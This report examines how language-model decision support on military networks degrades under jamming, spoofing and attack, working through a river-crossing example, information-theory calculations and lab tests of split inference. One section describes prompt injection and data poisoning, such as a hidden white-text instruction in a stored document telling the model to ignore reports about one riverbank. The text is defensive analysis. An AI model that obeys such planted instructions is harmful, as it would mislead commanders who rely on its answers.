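# Generative models on jammed, spoofed and attacked military networks, and the reliability of the decision support they give

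## How generative models are used on military networks, and what can go wrong on the way

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce new text, images or audio on request. Military staffs mainly use large language models, which work on text, to summarise reports, answer questions about them and draft plans. In this role, called decision support, the software informs or recommends and a person decides.

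A generative model in an office receives its inputs over a dependable network, but in war the military network it relies on may be contested, meaning that an enemy is trying to jam, spoof or break into it. US forces call the resulting conditions DDIL (denied, degraded, intermittent, limited). Some reports never arrive, some arrive hours old, and some come from the enemy. A language model will usually write a fluent answer even if the text it receives is incomplete or false, so the state of the network affects the quality of the advice.

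### What is in use

The US Defense Department runs a very large deployment of this kind called GenAI.mil, which gives its service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

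Reported user numbers for GenAI.mil are large and differ somewhat. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quoted James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Two days later, the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher figure than Mazol's total since the platform's launch. Mazol's number may have been out of date, since the trade outlet ExecutiveGov gave the same 1.7 million in its account of the August announcement.

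Most of this is office work in garrison. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, users praise the platform for memos, slides and award packages, and some doubt it does much more. Christina Dance, an adviser at the software company Workday, said in MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* that the department has given paperwork to its AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps) and kept them away from "the pointy end of the spear". Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, but in September that was still a plan.

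Palantir's Maven Smart System is used closer to operations. It combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence in one interface, and grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to Mazol, cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). During Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February, technical specialists at US Transportation Command built AI tools on top of Maven. One summarised State Department cables about bases and overflight rights. Another took about 15 seconds to give the commander an account of the previous day's movements, which had taken four or five people hours to prepare. Ryan Samuelson, the command's own chief data and AI officer, gave this estimate in an interview for *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*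 (Vincent, 2026).

Other tools are meant to help write the plan itself. Scale AI is working on Thunderforge, a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) says the company wants agents to help draft courses of action and test them overnight in thousands of simulations. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* cites results from the Pacific and European commands, but the 36 percent figure is a vendor's claim and does not measure the quality of the plans.

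Use in the field is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the Army tested its Next Generation Command and Control system in a ten-day exercise with some 10,000 participants at Fort Irwin, California. The system should let every level from the single soldier to the corps run AI software, though the general whose division tested it called it "functional but not optimized", according to Terrill (2026) in *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*. It is unclear how much of that software is generative. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to personnel at any echelon, on any network they may use, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

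In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described an agent that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. His team built this Spot Report Agent for the White House's World Cup task force, so it operated at home in peacetime. The example is still relevant here because a brigade also builds its picture of the battlefield from short reports of what somebody has just seen.

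### One question, from the river to the staff officer

In an invented example, a brigade faces a river with three crossings: a road bridge in the north, a ford in the middle, and a stretch of bank in the south where engineers could lay a pontoon bridge. The enemy has begun to cross in the south. At 06:00, an intelligence officer on the brigade staff types a question asking which crossing the enemy is using.

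There are three pieces of evidence. At 04:10 a drone photographed six vehicles near the ford. At 05:20 a patrol reported by voice radio that vehicles were driving over a pontoon bridge. A ground sensor beside the road bridge has counted nothing since midnight.

Each observation has to become data before a model can use it. The drone stamps its photograph with the time and a position from satellite navigation, and an analyst or an image-recognition program adds a caption. Speech-recognition software turns the patrol's words into text. Radio or satellite links carry the items to the brigade as packets, small blocks of data that travel separately. A server files the items in a document store with thousands of older reports, maps and manuals.

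Before the model receives the officer's question, a search program picks from the store the few items that best match the question and copies them into the prompt, the text that the model receives. This step is called retrieval. A common method converts the question and every document into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A document that matches closely can still be false or out of date. Unless the designers add a rule about dates, the search can select a well-worded report from last week over a clumsily worded one from this morning.

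The contents of the store therefore matter as much as the model. Staff Sgt. Star, the Army chatbot for recruiters that MeriTalk describes alongside Hetrick's agents, draws only on approved Army guidance. Gemini on GenAI.mil can check its answers against cached Google search results, and BGR reports that some service members fear this could corrupt its data. The department wants models to have access to more data. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) describes GenAI.mil as a way of bringing models to existing data, and says the department's enterprise data effort includes 800 sources. Adding sources gives a model more information to use, but also gives an enemy more places to plant harmful content.

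The model now produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing at each step which token is likely to come next. With all three items in the prompt, a good answer would say the enemy is at the southern site, cite the patrol's report and its time, and mention the earlier vehicles at the ford. The officer reads the answer, decides whether to believe it and briefs the commander, who may move the reserve south.

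This can go wrong even without enemy interference. Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating things that have no basis in their input, and they can be inconsistent. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), Johansson and Riihonen of Tampere University questioned Microsoft Copilot at length about military uses. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but when they repeated a conversation on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. Persistent questioning also drew the answer that delays made Copilot better suited to long-term analysis than to situations that need an immediate judgement. A model's account of its own limits is weak evidence, but the researchers observed the inconsistency directly. The version they tested, based on GPT-4 Turbo, is now old.

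### Where the model runs

The model the brigade queries can run in a distant data centre, on a server or laptop at the brigade, or across several devices. Each arrangement depends on the network in a different way.

A data centre can run the largest models. The officer's question and the answer are only a few kilobytes of text, so even a slow link can carry them, but it has to work in both directions when the officer asks. If the document store is in the data centre too, the brigade's reports must already have arrived there. Johansson and Riihonen conclude that commercial cloud services can supply most of what such a system needs, but they see a "severe concern" over access and operations security. Computing power may also run short even without jamming. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department did not have the capacity for AI in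 everything.

A local model runs on the unit's own hardware, so it can answer even when every outside link is down. The obstacle is size, because a model with 70 billion weights (the numbers set by training) takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the same model needs 35 gigabytes and fits on a powerful workstation, though it may be less accurate. A local model still needs the network for up-to-date facts. If it loses contact with the patrol and the drone, it will keep answering from stored documents that become more outdated by the hour. The Pentagon does not yet have the hardware it wants for this. Mazol listed computing "containerized at the edge", meaning packed in transportable units near the fighting, among the aims of the AI Arsenal programme, for which the department was still asking Congress for money in September.

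In split inference, several devices run one model together. A language model is a stack of layers, so one vehicle's computer can process the first half of the stack and send its intermediate results to a second vehicle, which does the rest. No single machine has to hold the whole model, but the vehicles have to exchange a lot of data. With a 70-billion-weight model, the first vehicle may have to send about 8,000 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, for each token. A 4,000-token prompt then becomes 64 megabytes of data, which takes more than eight minutes to send over a link of one megabit per second. The same prompt sent as plain text would take a fraction of a second. Compression reduces the load, but each new token of the answer needs another exchange between the vehicles, and if the link breaks, the answer stops partway through.

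### Jamming, spoofing and adversarial input

Jamming means transmitting interference so that a receiver loses some or all of a signal. It acts on the radio and satellite links between the patrol and the brigade, between the brigade and a data centre, or between two vehicles that share a model. A jammer can do damage without silencing a link, because added noise reduces how much data the link can carry. Claude Shannon's formula gives the maximum data rate of a noisy channel as C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the width of the channel in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A channel one megahertz wide, with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, can carry at most four megabits per second. If a jammer adds noise until the two are equal, the limit falls to one megabit per second, and messages still get through but have to queue.

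Spoofing means sending a false signal or message that the receiver takes for a genuine one. It can happen at the sensors, where false satellite-navigation signals may lead the drone to label its photograph of the ford with the position of the road bridge. It can also happen on the message network, where somebody with a captured radio or a stolen account sends a report in the patrol's name. Encryption and digital signatures block many forged messages from outsiders, but they don't catch the drone's wrong position, because the drone itself sent the report and signed it properly.

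An adversarial input is text, an image, audio or data that an attacker has made to cause a model to give a wrong or harmful output. It can enter wherever the model, or the software that prepares its input, takes in material from outside. In one form, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A captured document or a copied web page in the brigade's store might contain an instruction to ignore reports about the southern bank. In data poisoning, the attacker plants false or hostile items earlier, in the document store or in the data the model learns from.

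Spoofed material, such as a forged patrol report, would deceive a human reader as well as the model, whereas a hidden instruction works only on the model. An officer who opened the document might find the instruction absurd, or might never see it because it is in white type on a white page. An attacker who has broken into the network can forge reports or plant hidden instructions, and can also delete or change genuine reports stored there.

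### Four faults, and which of them people can see

From the model's end of the chain, all these causes come down to four faults in the information.

| Fault | Common causes | In the river example | What the officer can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Jamming, a destroyed relay, radio silence | The patrol's report never reaches the store, and the drone's photograph points to the ford | An error message if the link to the model is dead; often nothing if a report went missing earlier |
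| Late | A weakened link, a queue, a store that has not updated | The patrol's report arrives at 06:40, after the answer | A slow reply is obvious; an old source is obvious only if the answer gives its time |
| Corrupted | Noise on a voice channel, a transcription error, a message cut short | "No vehicles at the bridge" turns into "vehicles at the bridge" | Sometimes garbled text, sometimes a clean sentence that is wrong |
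| Forged or hostile | Spoofing, a stolen account, prompt injection, data poisoning | A message in the patrol's name puts the enemy at the road bridge | Usually nothing |

Whether anyone notices a loss depends on where it happens. If the brigade's own link to a data centre fails, the screen shows an error and the officer uses the map and radio instead. If jamming blocks the patrol's report, the report never reaches the store. Retrieval then supplies the next best match, and the model's answer, "the ford", looks no different from a well-founded one.

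Corruption also often goes unnoticed because a model's summary can remove the signs of it. Digital links check each packet for damage and discard the bad ones, which turns most corruption in transit into loss or delay. The remaining corruption tends to arise outside those checks, such as when software mistranscribes a shout over engine noise or a message stops before its last line. A person reading the raw text might notice an odd word or a missing ending, but the summary can leave the officer with a tidy paragraph that shows neither.

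### What reliability means here

Reliability in decision support has four parts, including availability and timeliness. Availability is the share of requests that get a usable answer at all. An answer is timely if it arrives before the commander has to decide and rests on information recent enough for the question. A two-day-old report may be recent enough to judge the strength of a bridge but useless for locating a column.

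Correctness means agreement with the facts on the ground, which is a stricter standard than agreement with the source documents. If a forged message falsely places the enemy at the road bridge and the model summarises it accurately, the summary will pass a test that compares it with its sources, but the brigade will still send its reserve to the wrong part of the river.

The fourth part is confidence that matches correctness, which statisticians call calibration. Of the answers a system gives with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be right; in symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p. Suppose again that the patrol's report is lost. The model then has no data on the pontoon bridge, the officer has no way to learn of it, and "the ford" may be the best guess available. If the answer includes a note that its newest sighting is nearly two hours old and that nothing has come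 in from the patrol, the officer has a reason to call the patrol before anybody moves. If the answer is the ford with 90 percent confidence, the officer may send the reserve without calling first.

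## Theory: why a forged report does more harm than a lost one

Short calculations give a first estimate of how much each fault should damage the brigade's answer. They depend on simplifying assumptions, several of which fail in real operations, but they provide a baseline for judging the experiments. For simplicity, suppose the staff has ruled out the road bridge, so the enemy is crossing either at the ford or in the south. Before any reports arrive, the two are equally likely.

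### Jamming: from noise to delay

The simplest kind of jammer, a barrage jammer, fills the whole channel with random noise. At the receiver, the jammer's power J adds to the natural noise N, so Shannon's formula becomes C = B log₂(1 + S/(N + J)). The table gives the resulting capacity for the one-megahertz channel from the earlier example, where S/N is 15 without jamming.

| Jammer power at the receiver | S/(N + J) | Capacity | Time to send a 10-megabyte update |
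|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 4 Mbit/s | 20 seconds |
| 4N | 3 | 2 Mbit/s | 40 seconds |
| 14N | 1 | 1 Mbit/s | 80 seconds |

Capacity falls more slowly than jamming power rises. Halving capacity again, to 0.5 Mbit/s, takes jamming power of about 35N, and no finite amount of power brings it to zero. A 200-byte written report takes less than two milliseconds to send even at 1 Mbit/s. In this model, jamming delays images, map updates and the intermediate results of split inference long before it stops the patrol's text.

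The formula assumes perfect error-correcting codes and a radio that always knows how strong the jamming is. Firouzbakht, Noubir and Salehi (2012), in *On the Capacity of Rate-Adaptive Packetized Wireless Communication Links under Jamming*, drop the second assumption. In their model, the radio must choose a data rate for each packet before it knows the jammer's power. If the rate is too high for the channel at that moment, the receiver loses the whole packet. They prove that a jammer that varies its power at random holds the link to the same rate as one that always transmits at full power, as long as its average power is above a certain threshold.

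The three power levels in the table illustrate this. Suppose the jammer is silent for a quarter of the packets, uses 4N for another quarter and uses 14N for the remaining half. Its average power is 8N. A radio sending at 4 Mbit/s gets a quarter of its packets through, one sending at 2 Mbit/s gets half, and one sending at 1 Mbit/s gets all of them. The average is 1 Mbit/s in every case, so the jammer limits the radio to the same throughput as a constant 14N would, with 57 percent of the power. Varying the power also makes a radio set to a high rate lose many of its packets, where the basic formula predicts only delay.

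### Delay: how a position report decays

Engineers measure delay from the receiver's side as age of information. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines it as Δ(t) = t − u(t), where t is the current time and u(t) is the timestamp of the freshest update received so far. Age grows by one minute every minute until a newer update arrives, then drops to that update's transit time, so its graph has a sawtooth shape.

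Jamming that doubles the time an update takes to send can make the information far more than twice as old. Suppose the brigade's software sends a 10-megabyte update every 30 seconds, in strict order. Without jamming, each update takes 20 seconds and the link keeps up. At a jamming power of 4N, each takes 40 seconds and a queue builds up. After an hour, the newest update to arrive is already 15.5 minutes old. If the software sent one update every 40 seconds instead, the age would never exceed 80 seconds. Yates and colleagues describe the general result that sending updates as fast as possible makes full use of a link but fills it with old updates.

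A vehicle moving at 40 km/h can be 10 kilometres away after 15 minutes. If it can drive in any direction, the area it could be in grows with the square of the report's age, from about 314 square kilometres after 15 minutes to about 1,257 after half an hour. Roads and the river reduce this a good deal. A report on the state of a bridge stays useful far longer, so the harm done by a given age depends on what is being reported. Yates and colleagues account for this with penalty functions that need not rise linearly with age.

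*Information Aging through Queues* (2018) proposes measuring freshness by mutual information, which is how much the received reports reduce uncertainty about the present state. With two equally likely crossings, a fresh and certain report provides one bit. Suppose the enemy switches between crossings at random, once an hour on average. After 15 minutes, a report that was correct when the patrol sent it is still correct with probability 0.80 and provides 0.28 bits. After an hour, the probability is 0.57 and the report provides about 0.01 bits.

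An old report therefore loses its value, but in this model it is never worse than no report, provided the reader knows its age and how often the enemy moves. If a summary omits the timestamp, the reader may trust an hour-old sighting as much as a new one.

### Loss against forgery: five reports

Suppose five observers independently report which of two crossings the enemy is using. Each is right with probability 0.8, and the staff follows the majority. If all five reports arrive, the majority is right with probability 10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.942. If two go missing at random, the majority of the remaining three is right with probability 3(0.8²)(0.2) + 0.8³ = 0.896. If the enemy instead replaces two of the five with messages that name the wrong crossing, the majority is right only if all three honest observers are, and the probability falls to 0.8³ = 0.512.

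The two losses reduced the staff's chance of being right by less than 5 percentage points, compared with 43 for the two forgeries. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of reports, with a coin toss to settle ties.

| Reports affected, out of five | Majority right if they are lost | Majority right if forgeries replace them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.819 |
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.512 |
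| 3 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0 |

A forged report does more harm than a lost one because it removes one vote and also adds one to the wrong side. If every report is lost, the staff can still guess and be right half the time, but three forged reports make them wrong every time.

Coding theory has the same two-to-one ratio. *Adversarial Network Coding* (2017) uses the condition that any two valid messages must differ in at least 2t + e + 1 places for a code to survive e missing symbols and t altered ones. If a sender transmits a yes or no five times, the two possible messages differ in five places, so the receiver can still recover the answer when four copies are missing or, if none are missing, when two are altered.

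### The share of forgeries that makes reports worthless

If a share f of all reports is forged and the forger always names the wrong crossing, a report picked at random is right with probability 0.8(1 − f). This equals 0.5 when f = 0.375. Once 37.5 percent of the reports are forged, a report carries no information about which crossing the enemy is using. Beyond that point reports are wrong more often than right, so a reader who trusts them does worse than one who ignores them. (A reader who knew the share could do better by believing the opposite.)

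If honest reports are right with probability p, the threshold share of forged reports is 1 − 1/(2p). It is 44 percent for p = 0.9 and 17 percent for p = 0.6, so an enemy needs fewer forgeries where darkness or smoke already makes honest observers less accurate.

These figures assume that the forger knows the truth. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, study an enemy who has captured some of the sensors in a network and knows only what those sensors observe. This forger can do no better than reverse each observation. If every sensor is wrong 20 percent of the time, the captured ones will therefore send the truth by accident 20 percent of the time. When a share f of the sensors is hostile, the probability that a report is right is 0.8(1 − f) + 0.2f, which falls to 0.5 only when half the sensors are hostile. Kailkhura and colleagues show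 that this threshold holds however accurate the sensors are. They assume that every message arrives, that observations are independent, and that the centre knows what share of its sensors are hostile but not which ones.

Below the threshold, a large enough number of reports can still settle the question. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) restates this result for networks in which no more than half the sensors are hostile. A brigade asking about one crossing has far fewer reports. If each report has a 30 percent chance of coming from a forger who knows the truth, a majority of 501 reports would be right more than 99 percent of the time, but a majority of five only 61 percent.

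Jamming helps the forger because it reduces the number of honest reports that the forgeries have to outvote. Suppose all five honest reports arrive and the enemy adds two false ones. At least four of the five observers must then be right for a correct majority, and the probability of that is 0.737. If the enemy also jams two of the honest reports, the probability of a correct majority drops to 0.512. Jamming two reports therefore lowers the probability by 23 percentage points when there are two forgeries, compared with 5 when there are none. Similarly, each false report lowers it by about 10 points when five honest reports arrive and by about 19 when only three do. Firouzbakht and colleagues note that jamming can be a prelude to spoofing, and this larger combined effect may be one reason for an enemy to use both.

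### When the radio link runs through the model

A network can damage reports before they reach the model. In split inference, the link also carries the model's intermediate results, so noise on the link changes the computation itself. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Channel-Induced Degradation in Edge Inference* (He, Yu and Zhu, 2026) puts an upper limit on the resulting damage. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the limit holds with a chosen high probability, such as 97.5 percent, over the random choice of training examples.

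The analysis treats the radio channel as an extra layer of the neural network. Training fixes the weights of an ordinary layer, but the channel multiplies the numbers passing through it by random weights and adds noise. He and colleagues bound the "wireless generalization error", which is the expected loss in use over the real channel minus the average loss during training. Loss is a score for how wrong the network's outputs are.

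For a network trained with a simulated channel, the bound is the sum of two terms. The first is the usual allowance for a limited number of training examples, and it shrinks as that number grows. The second is √(2σ₀²(I + D)), where σ₀ describes how widely the loss can vary, and D measures how far the statistics of the simulated channel differ from those of the real one. I measures how much the network has learned about the particular disturbances in its training, which will not recur exactly. Even when D is zero, the second term can be positive because of I.

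If the network was trained without channel noise, D can become infinite, which makes the bound useless. A second bound covers this case by multiplying the average distance between the real channel and a perfect one by a constant that limits how fast the loss can change.

In the accompanying test, which was very small, a two-layer network had to sort 1,000 points in a plane into two crescent-shaped groups, with a simulated radio link between the layers. When He and colleagues trained it without channel noise, its accuracy was 0.93 over a nearly perfect link and 0.58 over a link with severe fading and strong noise. The training loss was the same in both cases, so a developer looking only at training results would have had no warning. Training with the right channel statistics raised accuracy on the bad link to 0.84, and their own method raised it to 0.89. The bounds held but were loose. For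 the unprotected network on the bad link, the bound was about 7.2 and the actual figure was roughly 3.

The guarantee is hard to apply to a military network mainly because it assumes that the channel's disturbances are random and follow fixed statistics, but a jammer can change its power or timing in response to what the radios do. A model trained for one kind of jamming would then face another, D would grow, and the guarantee would weaken. If an attacker designs the disturbance to cause a particular error, a different kind of limit is needed, such as the bounds on attack power that researchers have derived for semantic communication (radio transmission in which neural networks encode and rebuild the content). The test also used a tiny classifier, so its accuracy figures can't be applied to a language model.

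### Where the calculations stop applying

A language model generates its answer from the reports that retrieval has selected, not by majority vote, and the answer may depend on the reports' order, their wording and how confident they sound. It could do better than a vote, for example by detecting that one message describes a bridge that does not exist, or worse, by following one detailed forgery over four terse genuine reports. The five-report example does not show which is more likely, so researchers have to measure it, as the WARBENCH benchmark does with separate conditions for missing and contradictory information.

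The reports may not be independent either. If three units forward the same forged message, the store may appear to hold three separate sightings. Five reports that all repeat one honest observation are right with probability 0.8, compared with 0.942 for the majority of five independent reports.

Disagreement between reports is weak evidence of an attack, because honest observers often disagree too. If five honest observers are each right 80 percent of the time, their reports conflict in 67 percent of cases. If two of the five reports are forged, that rises to 99 percent. A system that raised an alarm at every conflict would therefore catch nearly all such attacks, but it would also give a false alarm in two-thirds of the harmless cases.

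The calculation for lost reports assumed that they go missing at random, but an intelligent enemy has no reason to delete them at random. If the enemy read all five reports and deleted two correct ones, the majority would be right with probability 0.737 instead of 0.896. *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels* (2014) gives a similar result for a stream of bits. When a share p of the bits disappears at random, the channel can still carry 1 − p of its normal load. If an adversary watches the bits as they pass and chooses which to erase, the channel can carry only 1 − 2p. When a quarter of the bits are erased, the adversary's choice lowers the limit from 75 percent to 50 percent.

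A forged report does more harm than a lost one when the reports are interchangeable, but not when one report holds the only evidence. In the river example, the patrol's report is the only evidence of the pontoon bridge, so losing it leads to the same wrong answer that a successful forgery might produce. Encryption usually stops a jammer from reading reports, but the enemy may not need to read them to block the important ones. A jammer near the southern bank would block the radios of the units best placed to see the crossing, while reports from quieter stretches of the river continued to arrive.

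## Laboratory experiments: running models over lossy and jammed links

A study by He and colleagues tested channel noise on a network with only two layers. Other engineers have run similar tests on language models of roughly 1 to 30 billion weights. These ran over a wired network with artificial packet loss, over the public internet and in simulations of radio channels. None of them used a jammer. Their results show how sensitive a model is to a bad link, but not how it would perform in battle.

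### Why a split model uses the link so often

Engineers divide a language model among devices in two main ways. In pipeline parallelism, each device holds several complete layers, as in the earlier example of the two vehicles, and passes on its results once per token. In tensor parallelism, each device holds a slice of every layer, and all the devices work on the same layer at once. They send their partial results to a coordinating device, which must add them up before the next layer can start. This answers a single question faster because no device waits its turn, but the devices must exchange results at every layer for every token.

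In *HALO*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) count 2L(n − 1) messages to the coordinating device per token for a model with L layers on n devices. The factor of two arises because each layer has an attention part, which relates the tokens to each other, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so on eight devices it needs 448 messages per token. If each message fitted into one packet, a packet loss rate of 1 percent would leave about a 1 percent chance that all 448 arrived at the first attempt. A message is actually about 16 kilobytes and takes around a dozen packets, so the chance is even lower.

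The 448 messages add up to about 7 megabytes. A gigabit network carries that in less than a tenth of a second, but a shared radio link of one megabit per second would take nearly a minute per token, or more than three hours for a 200-token summary. Tensor parallelism therefore suits computers in one command post much better than vehicles several kilometres apart.

### What happens when the network resends lost packets

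To measure the effect of packet loss, Zheng and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a small language model, on eight small, cheap Raspberry Pi 4 computers connected by an ordinary gigabit switch. Software dropped a set share of packets on the coordinating device's link. The researchers compared TCP, the usual internet protocol for reliable delivery, which resends each lost packet until it arrives, with UDP, which sends each packet only once. With UDP, the coordinating device waited at most 10 milliseconds before continuing with whatever had arrived.

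The first two columns of times are averages over 64 tokens. The last two scale them up to a 200-token summary.

| Packet loss rate | TCP, per token | UDP, per token | 200 tokens with TCP | 200 tokens with UDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 899 ms | 793 ms | 3.0 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 1% | 1,532 ms | 766 ms | 5.1 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 2% | 2,068 ms | 818 ms | 6.9 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 5% | 3,984 ms | 935 ms | 13.3 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

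With TCP, losing one packet in a hundred made the model 70 percent slower, and losing one in twenty made it more than four times slower. The delay is so large because one missing packet holds up all eight computers. The coordinating device can't finish the sum until the last slice arrives, and the others can't start the next layer without the sum.

The table leaves out the time the model needs to process its prompt. In the software Zheng and colleagues used, a prompt token takes about as long as an output token. A 1,000-token bundle of reports would therefore add about 15 minutes with no loss and more than an hour at 5 percent loss with TCP. At that loss rate, a brigade that asked at 06:00 which crossing the enemy was using would get its answer at about 07:20.

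Raspberry Pis are far slower than the computers a military staff would use, so the absolute times can't be used to predict how long those computers would take. Faster processors would shorten the computing but not the wait for lost packets, so the wait would make up a larger share of the total. Zheng and colleagues saw a related effect in two larger models. Removing the wait helped the 8-billion-weight model more than the 13-billion-weight one, which spends a larger share of its time computing. The 5 percent loss rate is also low for a military network. Zheng and colleagues say that this rate can occur indoors, and they cite 10 percent or worse for mobile phone networks in areas with poor reception.

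### What it costs to carry on without them

UDP keeps the model fast by leaving gaps in its calculations. The timing test didn't measure how much these gaps harmed the answers, so Zheng and colleagues tested that separately, using a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B and a small set of school mathematics problems. They applied a 10 percent loss rate to a quarter of the model's neuron groups, which are blocks of related neurons that one device computes together.

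| Which results were lost | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 71.6% |
| A random selection | 44.4% |
| The strongest activations | 24.4% |
| The weakest activations | 70.0% |

An activation is the output of a neuron or group of neurons, and its strength is the size of the numbers in it. A few strong groups determine most of a layer's result, so losing weak ones barely changes it. When the same share of strong ones was lost, the model gave two-thirds fewer correct answers.

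The coordinating device adds up the partial results it has and continues. Unless the designers build in a warning, the answer arrives on time with no sign that parts of the calculation were missing.

Zheng and colleagues built HALO to make the losses fall on the groups with weak activations. A group's activation strength is unknown until a device has computed it, so they trained small extra networks to predict, one layer ahead, which groups will matter most. A scheduler then assigns the important groups to devices with good links and the unimportant ones to devices with bad links, without overloading any device. If packets from a bad link are late, the coordinating device continues without them after 10 milliseconds. The first layer still uses TCP because no prediction is available yet. The final step, which scores the candidate tokens, also uses TCP because an error there would directly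 affect the choice of word.

With eight devices, the 8-billion-weight model and 5 percent loss, HALO was 3.41 times as fast as TCP. Other settings gave smaller gains, some as low as 1.01 times. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.067 percentage points across two models, three sets of questions and loss rates of 1 to 5 percent on a quarter of the groups, compared with 2.91 points when random groups were on the bad links. The 2.91-point drop is much smaller than the 27-point drop in the first test, where the loss rate was at least twice as high and the model had to work through mathematics problems. Many of the later questions were multiple-choice. The effect of random loss on accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the task, so a single accuracy figure should not be applied to military summaries.

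A jammer could undermine HALO's method in two ways. The system measures each link before a request and relies on the link staying much the same until the answer is complete. If a jammer moved to a different frequency or vehicle in the meantime, the important groups could end up on the worst link. Jamming might also cut off one device completely for several seconds. If eight devices shared the model equally, an eighth of every layer would then be missing for many tokens in a row. The reported tests cover only scattered losses of up to 5 percent on a wired switch.

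### Split models over long distances

Pipeline parallelism needs far fewer exchanges and can work over much longer distances. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) divided the 32 layers of Mistral 7B between a desktop computer and a rented server. The desktop ran the first two and last two layers, and the server ran the 28 in between. Each token required one round trip over the internet, with about 8 kilobytes sent each way.

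Each token took 120 milliseconds, including about 77 for the round trip, 26 for computing on the desktop and 16 for computing on the server. The split model produced 8.3 tokens per second, compared with about 39 when the desktop ran the whole model. Cunningham used these measurements to project the speed at other round-trip times with a formula: tokens per second = a / (round-trip time + fixed overhead). The value a is the number of tokens the system accepts per round trip, and the overhead is about 43 milliseconds.

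| Round-trip time | Projected tokens per second, one at a time | Projected tokens per second, with lookahead | 200 tokens, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 15.9 | 18.6 | 13 seconds |
| 40 ms | 12.1 | 13.6 | 17 seconds |
| 80 ms | 8.1 | 8.8 | 25 seconds |
| 150 ms | 5.2 | 5.4 | 38 seconds |

Lookahead decoding is meant to produce more than one token per round trip. The software guesses the next few tokens from word sequences it has already produced, and the model checks all the guesses at once. On average, the model accepted only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per trip. Generation was about 27 percent faster for computer code, which is repetitive, but no faster for creative writing. The method did not change the text in Cunningham's tests, because the software keeps a guess only if the model would have chosen the same token.

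The formula may overestimate speed on bad links. On another provider's network, with round trips of 200 to 400 milliseconds, Cunningham measured 1.2 tokens per second, while the formula gives between 2.3 and 4.1. A different software set-up may explain part of the gap. Military satellite links can have even longer delays. A round trip to a ground station through a geostationary satellite takes about 480 milliseconds, and at that delay the formula gives fewer than two tokens per second, so a 200-token summary would take at least 105 seconds. That may be acceptable for a staff officer if the link holds. Cunningham's tests on the public internet did not include deliberate packet loss or interruptions.

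Splitting a model also creates a security problem. Intermediate results are lists of numbers rather than text, but Cunningham trained a simple program that recovered about 59 percent of the tokens from them. Keeping eight layers on the local computer instead of two reduced this to about 35 percent. The tests assumed a server that might read the data but would not change it. An enemy that captured one of the vehicles sharing a model could send back altered numbers, and Cunningham's system has no defence against that.

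### When channel error changes the chosen word

An error in a language model's calculation does not always change its answer. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In the simplest form of decoding, the software picks the token with the highest score. The logit gap Γ is the difference between the two highest scores. If an error changes every score by less than Γ/2, the software still picks the same token, because that token's lead over any other shrinks by less than Γ.

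This rule comes from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Aware MIMO AirComp for Distributed Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference over Wireless Edge Networks*. They also show that the probability that the chosen token changes is at most 4D/Γ², where D is the expected sum of the squared errors in all the scores and Γ is the top token's lead over the runner-up. If D = 0.04 and a model about to name a crossing scores "south" 4 points above "ford", the probability of a change is at most 1 percent. If the lead is only 1 point, the limit rises to 16 percent. Channel errors are therefore most likely to change an answer when the model's evidence is nearly balanced, and a staff is most likely to ask for help with such questions. The model also computes each new token from the text so far, so one changed token can affect the rest of the answer.

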